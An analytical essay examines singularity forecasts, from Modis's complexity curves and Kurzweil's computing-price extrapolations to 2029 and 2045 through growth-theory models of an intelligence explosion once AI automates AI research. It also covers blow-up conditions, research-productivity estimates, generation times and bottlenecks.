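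Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, which first appeared in 2022, says that the two curves fit about equally well except at the latest point. That point comes from the 45 years from nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor (about 1950) to the Internet (about 1995). The previous gap was 50 years, and on the exponential the latest one should have been less than half as long. The case for a peak therefore depends heavily on this one gap, and on nobody having missed a milestone within it.

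Modis also argues from physics. As cream mixes into coffee, disorder (entropy) rises throughout, but complexity peaks halfway through, when the swirls are hardest to describe. He thinks human society is near that halfway point. The comparison is loose because the coffee cup is a closed system, while the world of his milestones, as he acknowledges, is open.

Modis (2025) raises the memory objection himself in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*. He recalls being told that Facebook was as important as the Internet, and wondering whether anyone would think so in a thousand years. He answers that the greatest milestones survive in memory, and that his curve depends mostly on the six since the Renaissance, which is too recent for people to have forgotten any. But the historian of 1525 built his whole pattern from 80 years, so a short period does not remove the objection. A curve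 with three adjustable constants is also poorly tested when it is fitted mostly to six points.

### The forecasts so far

Curves fitted to the same milestones imply very different dates for the next milestone after the Internet. Modis gives the first two rows, and the third follows from Korotayev's formula, though Korotayev expects change to slow down.

| Curve | Milestones expected after 1995 |
|---|---|
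| Modis, bell curve | 2033, 2078, 2146 |
| Modis, exponential | 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020, 2021 |
| Hyperbola ending in 2029 | 2012, 2020, 2024, 2026 |

Modis, who had also drawn up the list and made the forecast, reported in the 2022 paper that none of the five milestones predicted by the exponential trend had arrived. That is reasonable by his standard, which requires something on the scale of nuclear energy or the Internet, though others might count smartphones or gene editing.

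Modis had forecast the next milestone for 2033 and listed AI as one candidate, along with robotics, nanotechnology and a human mission to Mars. In 2025 he counted AI as that milestone and dated it to 2023, 28 years after the Internet milestone. His bell curve had predicted a gap of 38 years and his exponential curve 13, so the bell curve was closer, but change had sped up more than it predicted.

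He then fitted a new bell curve to 14 milestones of human history. One of the four main lists behind them came from ChatGPT, and he checked and edited it. The dates had changed considerably. The 2002 dates put the appearance of *Homo sapiens* at 555,000 years ago and the taming of fire at 325,000. Fire now comes first, at 700,000 years ago, followed by *Homo sapiens* at 300,000. The curve's rise before the Renaissance still looks exponential.

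Modis's new peak lies about 70 per cent of the way from the Internet to AI, or roughly 2015, some 25 years later than the peak he found in 2002. Both times he placed the peak close to the time of writing, which is also where someone who remembers recent events better than older ones would place the most eventful period in history.

Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, keeps the new curve and expects the next milestone around 2050, probably a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. He expects it to add less complexity than AI did. Under his definition, nobody can calculate how much complexity AI added until the next milestone arrives, so the claim that the peak has passed can't be tested yet.

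## Kurzweil's forecast from the growth of computing

Critics extended Kurzweil's milestone chart to absurd conclusions, and he answered that his dates came mainly from the price of computing. That evidence is better in that anyone can look up what a machine cost and how many calculations it did per second, while the choice of milestones is a matter of opinion. Getting from computing prices to 2029 and 2045 takes several more steps, and the prices support only some of them.

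### The law of accelerating returns

The 2001 essay sets out the argument, and Kurzweil (2005) used it in *The Singularity Is Near* to put the singularity in 2045. He argues that each "paradigm", his word for one method of solving a problem, follows a logistic curve, or S-curve, and levels off as it nears its limits. In computing he counts five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Each time one neared its limits, another took over, so the number of calculations a dollar could buy kept rising. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the fifth paradigm, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019.

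In *celebrating*, a web page of essays for the book's fifteenth anniversary, Kurzweil explains why a successor to each computing method should arrive in time. As a method matures, investors put money into replacements, and usually one replacement already works in some niche. In the 1950s, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, and by then transistors already had a market in portable radios.

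A series of S-curves can grow exponentially, or faster or slower than that, depending on when each new method arrives. Suppose every method improves computing a thousandfold before it levels off. If a new one takes over every 20 years, the series grows exponentially and doubles about every two years. If the intervals lengthen to 40 and then 80 years, growth is slower than exponential. If they keep halving, the series reaches infinity within 40 years. The law is therefore a claim about this timing, and computing has changed methods only four times in its history.

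Kurzweil also gives a small mathematical model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the knowledge of how to build computers. V is proportional to W, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V, so dW/dt = cW and both grow exponentially. To get faster growth he adds spending on computing, which itself grows exponentially at some rate g:

dW/dt = cWe^(gt)

The percentage growth rate of knowledge, W, is now ce^(gt), which rises exponentially, so W follows a double exponential. In the solution printed in the 2001 essay, the exponent grows only with t², which is slower. The extra acceleration comes entirely from the rise in spending and would stop if spending stopped rising. The model has no term for ideas becoming harder to find.

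He fitted a double exponential to his 49 machines, whose power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. The number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys is

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 1900 this gives one calculation every 28 hours or so, and for 2000 about 2.5 billion a second.

### From the price of computing to 2029

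The next step is an estimate of how much computing a human brain does. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil scales up from parts of the brain that engineers had already imitated:

- Moravec estimated that a computer needs a billion instructions per second to match the image processing of a patch of retina. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than that patch, which gives roughly 10^14 calculations per second.
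- Lloyd Watts, who modelled human hearing, needed 10^11 to locate sounds as well as people do. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, which again gives about 10^14.
- A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum needed 10^8, which gives 10^15 for the whole brain.

Kurzweil rounds these estimates up to 10^16 to be cautious. All three methods assume that the rest of the brain needs about as much computing, per unit of weight or per neuron, as the parts engineers understand best. Those parts handle vision, hearing and movement, and may not be typical. In his 2001 essay, he had reached a similar number, 2 × 10^16, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection.

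On Kurzweil's chart, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second by 2025. Specialised chips could make repetitive calculations a thousand times cheaper, which he counted as a gain of about eight years, and idle computers on the Internet could provide another factor of 100 or more. He therefore expected brain-level hardware for $1,000 by around 2020. He thought the software would take about a decade longer, until roughly 2030, and he settled on 2029.

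Kurzweil based that decade on his view of how fast scientists were scanning and modelling the brain, not on the chart, and it matters more than anything the chart shows. He acknowledged in 2001 that hardware is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level machines, so 2029 combines an extrapolation of computing prices with a judgement about neuroscience.

### From one brain to 2045

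For the second date, Kurzweil compares all the computing power people build in a year with that of all human brains. Ten billion brains at 10^16 calculations per second each make 10^26 in total. He assumes that the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030, which is a billion times $1,000.

Kurzweil forecasts that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy at least 10^17 calculations per second, so a year's new machines will supply 10^26 and match the computing capacity of all human brains. He doesn't call this the singularity, because it will not yet expand human intelligence very much. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second. A year's new machines will then supply 10^35, a billion times the human total, which is why he sets the date of the singularity at 2045.

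The two figures in this calculation are hard to reconcile. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 calculations per second takes about 30 doublings, or one every five or six months between the early 2030s and 2045. In Kurzweil's own formula, the doubling time is still about eight months in 2045. The appendix to the same book says $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second in 2049. For 2045 the formula gives about 2.4 × 10^24, which would make that year's machines about 24 million times as powerful as humanity, rather than a billion times.

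### If the brain estimate is wrong by a factor of 1,000

Kurzweil gives a figure a thousand times higher, 10^19, for simulating the detailed behaviour of every neuron. He thinks this level of detail is necessary only for copying a particular person's mind. If human-level intelligence needed it too, each date would be later by the time computing takes to double ten times. The table shows this delay, with the rest of the forecast unchanged.

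| Doubling time of computing per dollar | Delay | 2029 becomes | 2045 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula (about 10 months, later 8) | 9 and 6 years | 2038 | 2051 |
| 1 year | 10 years | 2039 | 2055 |
| 2.5 years | 25 years | 2054 | 2070 |

Kurzweil was right that an error of several orders of magnitude in his estimate of the brain's computing needs would move his dates only a little, as long as computing keeps doubling at his pace. At a slower pace, an underestimate of that size would delay them by decades. If the brain instead needs a thousand times less computing than he assumed, the hardware was affordable long ago, and only the lack of software has prevented human-level machines.

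### A threshold without an infinite value

Kurzweil does not forecast that anything will become infinite in 2045. In the 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec that Ord cites, he explained that he doubts a finite world can produce infinite knowledge. The appendix to his 2005 book shows that growth proportional to W² would reach infinity at a finite date, then replaces W² with W log W, which gives a double exponential. He argues that each user's benefit from a network grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the network's size. The blog post *singularity as phase transition* (2011) describes it as curious that he derived hyperbolic growth and promptly dismissed it.

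Limited resources rule out lasting double exponential growth as well as hyperbolic growth. Kurzweil puts the capacity of the whole universe at about 10^90 calculations per second, and by his formula $1,000 would buy that much in about 2131. Since both curves must eventually fail, limited resources are no reason to prefer the double exponential to the hyperbola for the next few decades.

In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess objects to the repeated speed-ups. He starts from Kurzweil's claim that the whole twentieth century amounted to 20 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. The next equal amount of progress would take 14 years, the one after that seven, "and so on", which Bess thinks soon becomes absurd. If the steps kept halving, infinitely many would fit before 2028. But Kurzweil's stated rule is that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and under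 that rule the first four steps take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These steps keep shrinking, but too slowly to converge on any date.

Kurzweil's projection does not reach infinity at any date, so 2045 depends on how far machine power must exceed human intelligence before he calls it a singularity. At the pace his calculation assumes, a threshold of a million times human intelligence instead of a billion would move the date about five years earlier, and a threshold equal to human intelligence would move it to the early 2030s. In *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* he dated the singularity to "around the mid 2040s by my estimation". He added that people who merge with the technology will be able to keep up and will not notice a break.

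### Has computing kept to the curve?

The economist William Nordhaus assembled a longer record in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), comparing machines by the work they could do. He found that performance had improved on hand calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, which supports Kurzweil on the size of the change. But he also found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, when electronic machines arrived. On a logarithmic plot, a slow trend followed by a fast one can look like a single upward curve, and a double exponential fitted across the break will keep curving upwards even if growth since the war has been steady.

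Data from after 2005, which Kurzweil had not seen, can be used to test his forecast. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI examined 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021. Graphics chips do many simple calculations at once and later became the standard hardware for AI. Their performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, whereas Kurzweil's formula predicts a doubling about every year over the same period. Epoch later estimated that performance per dollar for AI chips grows by around 30 per cent a year, which is about the same pace as it found for graphics chips.

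A single product shows how large the gap has become. Nvidia launched its RTX 5090 graphics card in January 2025 at $1,999, with about 105 trillion calculations per second at the usual 32-bit precision. That is 5 × 10^13 for $1,000, but the formula gives 5 × 10^16 for 2025, almost a thousand times more. The formula had reached the card's level in about 2016, so computing was some nine years behind schedule. (The price excludes the rest of the computer and takes no account of inflation, and these two errors partly cancel.)

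Kurzweil's defenders can point to a more favourable figure. AI programs often need only rough numbers, and Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion calculations per second for the same card with 4-bit numbers and some further shortcuts. By this count, $1,000 in 2025 bought 1.7 × 10^15 calculations per second, still only about a sixth of the 10^16 Kurzweil had expected by 2020, and the delay shrinks to between four and five years. This count is arguably the fair one, since signals in the brain are imprecise too and Kurzweil did expect specialised chips to bring a large gain. But engineers can't keep gaining speed by using fewer bits for long, because every number needs at least one.

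Kurzweil's account of how computing would grow has been no more accurate than his numbers. He expected three-dimensional molecular circuits, most likely made from carbon nanotubes, to replace flat chips as those reached their limits. Instead, the industry kept improving silicon, and AI companies got more computing mostly by buying many more chips. Graphics chips are still integrated circuits and so belong to his fifth method, although they began in a niche, video games, as his account suggests a successor would.

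### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves objected mainly that better hardware would not be enough without advances in software. They argued that human-level software requires a scientific understanding of human thought, which doesn't grow exponentially. In their view, the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, an effect they called the "complexity brake". They did not think the singularity impossible, but they thought that reaching it by 2045 would take breakthroughs nobody could foresee. They also regarded the law of accelerating returns as a description of past progress that could stop holding.

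Kurzweil replied the same month in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He argued that the combined result of many unpredictable research projects can be predictable, just as the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of a gas very well even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. He denied that software stands still, and cited a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms a factor of 43,000.

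Kurzweil's answer to the brake itself was that the brain's design is simpler than the brain. In his 2005 book, he calculated that the human genome holds about 800 million bytes, which compress to between 30 and 100 million because so much of it repeats, and that slightly more than half of that describes the brain at the start of life. The genome describes the basic wiring of the cerebellum once, and the growing brain then repeats it billions of times. The size of the compressed genome sets an upper limit on how much design information anyone has to find, but it doesn't show how hard that information will be to find. A short description can take a very long time to discover, and the genome works only inside a cell that already has the machinery to read it.

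The AI of the past decade fits neither side's expectations. Developers got remarkable results by training large neural networks on text and other data, without first understanding human thought or the inner workings of the networks. That makes the complexity brake a much weaker argument about AI than it seemed in 2011, though it may still hold for neuroscience. It also undercuts Kurzweil's reasoning for 2029, because he called copying the brain's design the "most compelling scenario" and expected tiny robots to scan the brain from inside by 2030. He deserves some credit for describing another route in his 2001 essay, in which computers would learn to read during the 2010s and then work through all of the world's literature. That is a fair description of how language models learn, though his dates were a few years early.

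His hardware estimate is of little use for predicting when such methods will succeed. The fastest supercomputers passed 10^14 calculations per second around 2005 and 10^16 in 2011, so on either estimate a few laboratories have had the computing power of a brain for at least fifteen years. For most of that time they had no software close to human-level intelligence. His estimate also covers only the calculations a brain does each second, not the total it needs for learning. At 10^16 per second, a brain would do about 6 × 10^24 calculations in its first twenty years. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used around three times as many to train GPT-4, which could write essays and pass exams but still failed at many things that most adults find easy.

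### What Kurzweil kept and changed

Kurzweil's sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps both dates. The main change to the calculation is a lower estimate of the brain's computing speed, which drops from 10^16 to about 10^14 calculations per second, the bottom of his 2005 range. The best machine on his updated chart, from 2023, does about 130 billion calculations per second for each dollar, or 1.3 × 10^14 for $1,000. That falls short of the old estimate by a factor of almost 80 but meets the new one in 2023, the year given in the appendix of the 2005 book.

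The lower estimate may well be better. But a reduction of this size should bring later dates forward by six or seven doublings, and the dates have not changed. Slower hardware and the lower estimate for the brain happen to offset each other, which suggests that Kurzweil now keeps the dates fixed and adjusts the calculation to fit them.

Kurzweil has also reduced the size of the change he expects. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical essay, quotes his earlier promise that by 2045 "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines. In interviews about the 2024 book, he spoke of a millionfold increase by the same year. Nobody knows how to measure either increase, but he cut the figure a thousandfold without changing the date, which shows that the date depends only loosely on the figure.

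### How his earlier predictions have fared

Supporters often say that 86 per cent of Kurzweil's predictions have come true, a figure that comes from his own grading. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he graded 147 predictions for 2009 that he had made in a 1999 book. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and three as wrong.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade the predictions from the same book, and they were less generous. They judged fewer than half of the predictions for 2009 to be true or mostly true. When he repeated the exercise for 2019, they judged more than half to be plainly false. Much of the disagreement over 2009 concerns wording. Kurzweil tends to count a technology as having arrived once somebody sells it, while other readers take him to mean that people commonly use it. The poor result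 for 2019 is harder to explain away, and it is more relevant to his forecasts for 2029 and 2045, which he also made decades ahead.

Kurzweil's predictions about raw computing power have been his most accurate. In 2005 he expected supercomputers to reach 10^16 calculations per second early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. In 2001 he had expected twice that speed by 2010, which was about two years too early.

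Kurzweil's forecasts have been less accurate when they also depended on people, bodies or products. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, he wrote that by 2009 computers would disappear, and that glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto the retina and surround the wearer with virtual reality. He also expected fast wireless Internet everywhere, which was at least spreading by then. In about 2001 he thought that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. That did not happen, and in a lecture at MIT in October 2025 he put that point at roughly 2032, about 21 years later than he had first forecast.

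His forecast for 2029 has been steadier. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029, with Kurzweil betting that one would. In a Turing test, judges hold typed conversations and try to tell the machine from a person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, reports that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time after five-minute conversations. The rules of the bet require two-hour interviews with each of three judges. Kurzweil has also said that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". No typed conversation can test that, so he could win the bet and still be wrong about 2029.

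## Growth theory: when a feedback loop leads to a singularity

With slightly stronger feedback in Kurzweil's equations, his double exponential would have become a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth theory, the branch of economics that studies how technology and output drive each other's growth, can be used to find how strong the feedback must be for this to happen. It starts from a mechanism instead of a fitted curve, so a date derived from it depends on facts about research that people can try to measure.

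### The blow-up condition

Let A stand for the level of technology or machine ability, and suppose that its speed of growth depends only on that level:

dA/dt = f(A)

At this speed, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

A becomes infinite at t* if the integral converges, meaning it has a finite total, and never reaches infinity if the integral diverges. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. It also requires f(A) to always stay above zero, because growth would stop at any level where f(A) fell to zero.

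With f(A) = cA, the integral up to level A is log(A/A₀)/c, where log is the natural logarithm. This increases without limit, so exponential growth has no singularity. With f(A) = cA^(1+ε), the integral up to infinity is 1/(cεA₀^ε), which is finite for every ε above zero. The borderline case is f(A) = A log A, which produces the double exponential. Its integral is log(log A) minus a constant, which also increases without limit, but extremely slowly.

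The table shows how long each kind of growth takes to reach a given level, in arbitrary units of time. All three start from A = 2.72, where log A is 1.

| Level reached | dA/dt = A | dA/dt = A log A | dA/dt = A^1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| 10^100 | 229 | 5.4 | 9.0 |
| 10^1,000,000 | 2.3 million | 14.7 | 9.0 |
| infinity | never | never | 9.0 |

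The double exponential has no singularity, yet it stays ahead of the singular curve until both have passed about 10^3,700. Any real quantity with a ceiling below that would reach the ceiling sooner on the double exponential. The blow-up condition therefore determines whether a curve has a singularity, but growth that fails the condition isn't necessarily slow.

The condition is also hard to test. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose measuring how steeply the speed of improvement rises with capability, and a more than proportional rise would be the warning sign. Ord objects that the integral extends to infinity, so measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless one assumes that the same formula holds beyond it. Feedback could be strong for years and then weaken. Jafari and colleagues' argument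 from physical limits is stronger. If electricity or memory bandwidth caps the speed of improvement, the integral diverges, which rules out a singularity whatever the earlier measurements showed.

### Solomonoff's halving times

The simplest loop that meets the condition comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who described it in 1985. In Ord's retelling, computers double in speed every two years, and at some point AI systems take over the research that produces faster computers. Once the computers are twice as fast, the AI researchers running on them work twice as fast too, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months. The total time is

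2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

This is again the hyperbola with ε = 1, the curve from the earlier worked example with every year shortened to a tenth of a year. Here, though, the shrinking times follow from a stated cause. Moravec later showed that the speed need not fully double each time.

Solomonoff's loop assumes that every doubling requires the same amount of research. But chip makers have needed more and more researchers and money to keep up the pace of improvement, so a realistic model has to let the research needed per doubling increase.

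### AI systems in place of researchers

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of technology that does so:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ measures how productive each one is. The exponent λ describes how research output changes when more people work at once. Jones took it to be at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number usually less than doubles their output. The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

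With a constant number of researchers, any β above zero makes growth slower than exponential. In Jones's model, a growing population supplies more researchers.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Let C be the computing power they run on, and let A measure the efficiency of their software. Twice the efficiency means that the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

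dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is constant, this is the growth equation used throughout, with a feedback exponent of

ε = λ − β

Doubling A multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ, because there are more AI researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because new ideas are harder to find. The equation produces a singularity if λ is greater than β, that is, if the returns ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1. Kremer's loop had people instead of AI researchers.

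Ord points out that this is a model of a labour explosion more than an intelligence explosion, because A is the number of researchers the computers can run and doesn't measure how clever each one is. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also choose to work on making their successors more intelligent.

### The estimates of λ and β

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use this model in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* to argue that governments should prepare for an intelligence explosion. The 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, which would be among the companies running such a feedback loop.

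They first estimate how large the AI workforce could be. OpenAI's computers can generate around 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a researcher up to a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be about ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

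They set the exponents at λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39 and ε about 0.39. Both exponents are averages of the central estimates for three areas of AI research in Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Ho and Whitfill think the debate relies on weak data and that experiments would be the best way to improve it.

Such estimates rely on Jones's equation, in which the growth rate of A stays steady only if L^λ and A^β grow at the same rate. r therefore equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of the research workforce. If a field's researchers double in number every two years and its software becomes twice as good every year, r is 2. Ho and Whitfill measured the workforce by counting the different people who had published papers in each area, and measured progress by how much less computing it took to train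 a system to a given standard.

Both measures are rough. Counting authors leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas drive progress, or includes too many of them if the field is defined broadly. The second measure is training efficiency, but the model requires the efficiency of running a system, which determines how many AI researchers the same computers can run. More efficient training produces a better system, and we can only guess how many extra researchers that is equivalent to. Chan and colleagues call their assumption about this "potentially questionable".

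The most serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period. Some software improvements help only on large computers, so part of the progress credited to researchers may have come from hardware. In that case r would be lower once computing power stopped growing. Other errors make the estimates too low. The estimates mostly ignore improvements made after a system's initial training, and a few brilliant AI researchers might achieve things that millions of mediocre ones could not.

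The 90 per cent intervals for r in the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, at which even the idealised model would produce no singularity.

A λ of 1.40 is also surprising, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by about 2.6, whereas Jones expected a factor of two at most. Growing hardware could explain this as well. Lowering λ to 1 would require lowering β from 1.01 too, since the data constrain their ratio, r, more tightly than either one separately. If r stays at 1.39, β falls to 0.72 and ε to 0.28.

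### Working out a date

The integral for the singularity date contains the term cA₀^ε, which is just the percentage growth rate at the start. Calling that rate g gives

t* = 1/(εg)

Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that software improvements alone double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. This corresponds to a g of about 0.154 per month. The table shows the resulting dates for various values of r, with β kept at 1.01.

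| r | ε | Months until A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | −0.28 | never |
| 1 | 0 | never |
| 1.07 | 0.07 | 93 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 65 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 32 |
| 1.39 | 0.39 | 17 |
| 1.9 | 0.91 | 7 |
| 3.21 | 2.23 | 3 |

Every value in the table lies within at least one of the three intervals, so the data are compatible with a singularity three months after full automation, one after nearly eight years, or none at all. These times are measured from the day AI systems do all the research, and the model doesn't predict that date. The starting pace is also an assumption, because the 4.5-month figure describes progress by human researchers with growing computing power.

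The dates are most sensitive to ε when it is close to zero, since halving ε doubles the wait. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that if ε could be any positive number, however small, and values near zero are about as likely as others, the average waiting time is infinite, even though a singularity is certain. A forecaster who is unsure about ε in this way can still give a median date.

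Li and colleagues also simulate improvements that arrive at random. This leaves the threshold at r = 1 but spreads out the dates of the singularity. With ε = 0.39, if each step improves A by 1 per cent, nine-tenths of simulated singularities arrive after 15.5 to 17.9 months. If each step doubles A, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months. The researchers stress that these numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts.

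Chan and colleagues also arrive at a figure of 17 months, but for a different event. They calculate how long it takes for progress to become ten times faster than it is today, so that a year's worth would take about five weeks. With ε = 0.39, each doubling of A takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, and nine doublings, beginning with one of 4.5 months, take about 17 months in total. If those shrinking doublings continued for ever, A would become infinite at month 19. (The formula above gives a slightly earlier date because growth already speeds up during the first doubling, which then takes just under four months.)

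They treat the infinite value as the point where the model breaks down. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, however many researchers there are, and hardware has a maximum speed. They add that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI reaches physical limits, and that economists have tested these equations only on growth of a few per cent a year. The model cannot hold to the end because, in the last two months before the singularity, the tenth doubling would take 12 days and the twentieth about 19 hours, while training a leading AI system can now take three months or more.

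### The time that each round takes

Ord's main argument is that the equation dA/dt = f(A) leaves out the time a feedback loop takes to go round. In the equation, every gain is immediately available for further research, but AI researchers first have to find an improvement, test it and build it into the next system. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, by analogy with populations and nuclear chain reactions.

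A feedback loop with a fixed generation time cannot produce a singularity, as in the models of Bellina and colleagues that move in separate steps. Only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, however large. Suppose that A starts at 1 and each round adds A² to it. Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², A would reach infinity after one unit of time. In separate rounds, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. If each round takes three months, A is still finite after two and a half years, though it has 209 digits.

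A singularity requires generation times that shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. Generations of 3, 1½, ¾ months and so on, each half as long as the last, add up to six months. If the nth generation instead takes 3/n months, the times are 3, 1½, 1, ¾ and so on, their sum is infinite, and there is no singularity. When the sum is finite, even adding 1 to A in each generation takes A to infinity, because infinitely many generations occur in a finite time.

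Falling doubling times are therefore not enough evidence of a coming singularity. In the A² example, each round multiplies A by a larger factor than the last, so the doubling time falls towards zero, even though every round takes three months.

Ord's conclusion doesn't require progress to come in separate steps, so it can still hold if AI companies make thousands of overlapping improvements rather than one big one every three months. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a smooth equation in which research today depends on the AI workforce of some time ago. In this equation, any fixed delay, however short, rules out a singularity. Instead, A grows roughly as a double exponential, and its logarithm grows by a factor of r during each delay.

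A realistic delay also slows growth considerably. With r = 1.39 and a three-month delay, their equation gives a value of A between ten and eleven times its starting level after 17 months, when A would be infinite without the delay. A 512-fold improvement, the nine doublings in Chan and colleagues' calculation, takes about two and a half years instead of 15 months.

Generation times could well shorten, because companies can improve a trained model repeatedly without starting again, and more efficient training takes less time. Ord doubts that they can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are very short, such as an AI system rewriting the software tools around it in seconds, but he expects such loops to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. By contrast, designing a successor to today's chip-making technology takes decades.

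If generation times fall to some minimum and each round improves A by a fixed percentage, growth first accelerates and then settles into a new, much faster exponential. Ord considers this quite plausible. If each round doubles A and the minimum is one month, A grows about 4,000-fold a year. Later, A approaches a ceiling and the curve flattens into a logistic. An accelerating curve could then mark a real break, the change from human to machine speed, but the date at which it is calculated to reach infinity would be meaningless. Ord adds that AI research at ten times its present speed would be dangerous even if it never accelerated further.

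He also warns that some measures can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. One example is the average time between failures, which engineers use to measure reliability. If a machine stops failing, that time becomes infinite, but the share of tasks it completes correctly only rises to 100 per cent.

### One task that no machine can do

In the model so far, AI systems do all of the research. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, examines what happens if they do only part of it. The paper builds on the economist William Baumol's observation that industries with fast-rising productivity tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Farming, for example, became enormously more productive and now accounts for a small part of output in rich countries. As such industries shrink, growth comes to depend on the work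 that remains difficult.

Suppose a research project has ten steps, each of which takes a person one day. AI takes over nine of them, but nobody can automate the tenth.

| Speed of AI compared with a person | Time for the project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 days | 1 |
| 10 | 1.9 days | 5.3 |
| 100 | 1.09 days | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.009 days | 9.9 |
| unlimited | 1 day | 10 |

The first tenfold improvement in AI makes research more than five times faster, but raising AI from a hundred to a thousand times human speed adds only 8 per cent. Once research reaches its maximum speed-up, further improvements in A no longer enlarge the effective workforce. Jones's original equation with a constant number of researchers then applies again, and its integral diverges for any β above zero.

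This argument assumes that the tenth step can never be automated. If AI takes over half of it, the maximum speed-up becomes 20, and if AI then takes over half of what is left, it becomes 40. A singularity would require infinitely many such halvings in a finite time, as in Solomonoff's sum, but with the remaining human work halving instead of the doubling time. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek model a version of this in a 2026 paper. As Chan and colleagues summarise it, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could produce infinite growth in the model despite such bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues also say that nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

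### Is computing power the bottleneck?

AI systems doing research would need computers both to run on and for their experiments. The supply of computers grows slowly because chip factories take years to build. If experiments are essential, computing power would limit the pace of research, like the tenth step.

Economists often describe such cases with a formula that combines two inputs, here research labour L and computing power C:

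speed of progress = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so even unlimited labour can raise the speed only to 2^(−1/ρ) times C. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers ρ = −0.2 and finds that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster. The formula above, which weights the two inputs equally, gives a limit of 32 for the same ρ. The limit is only 2 when ρ = −1 and 1,024 when ρ = −0.1, and there is no limit when ρ is zero or above.

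A fairly small change in ρ therefore determines whether limited computing power would prevent an intelligence explosion or hardly matter. Even if progress could speed up by at most a factor of 30, a year's progress would take 12 days for as long as ideas didn't get much harder to find, and few people would deny that this was an explosion.

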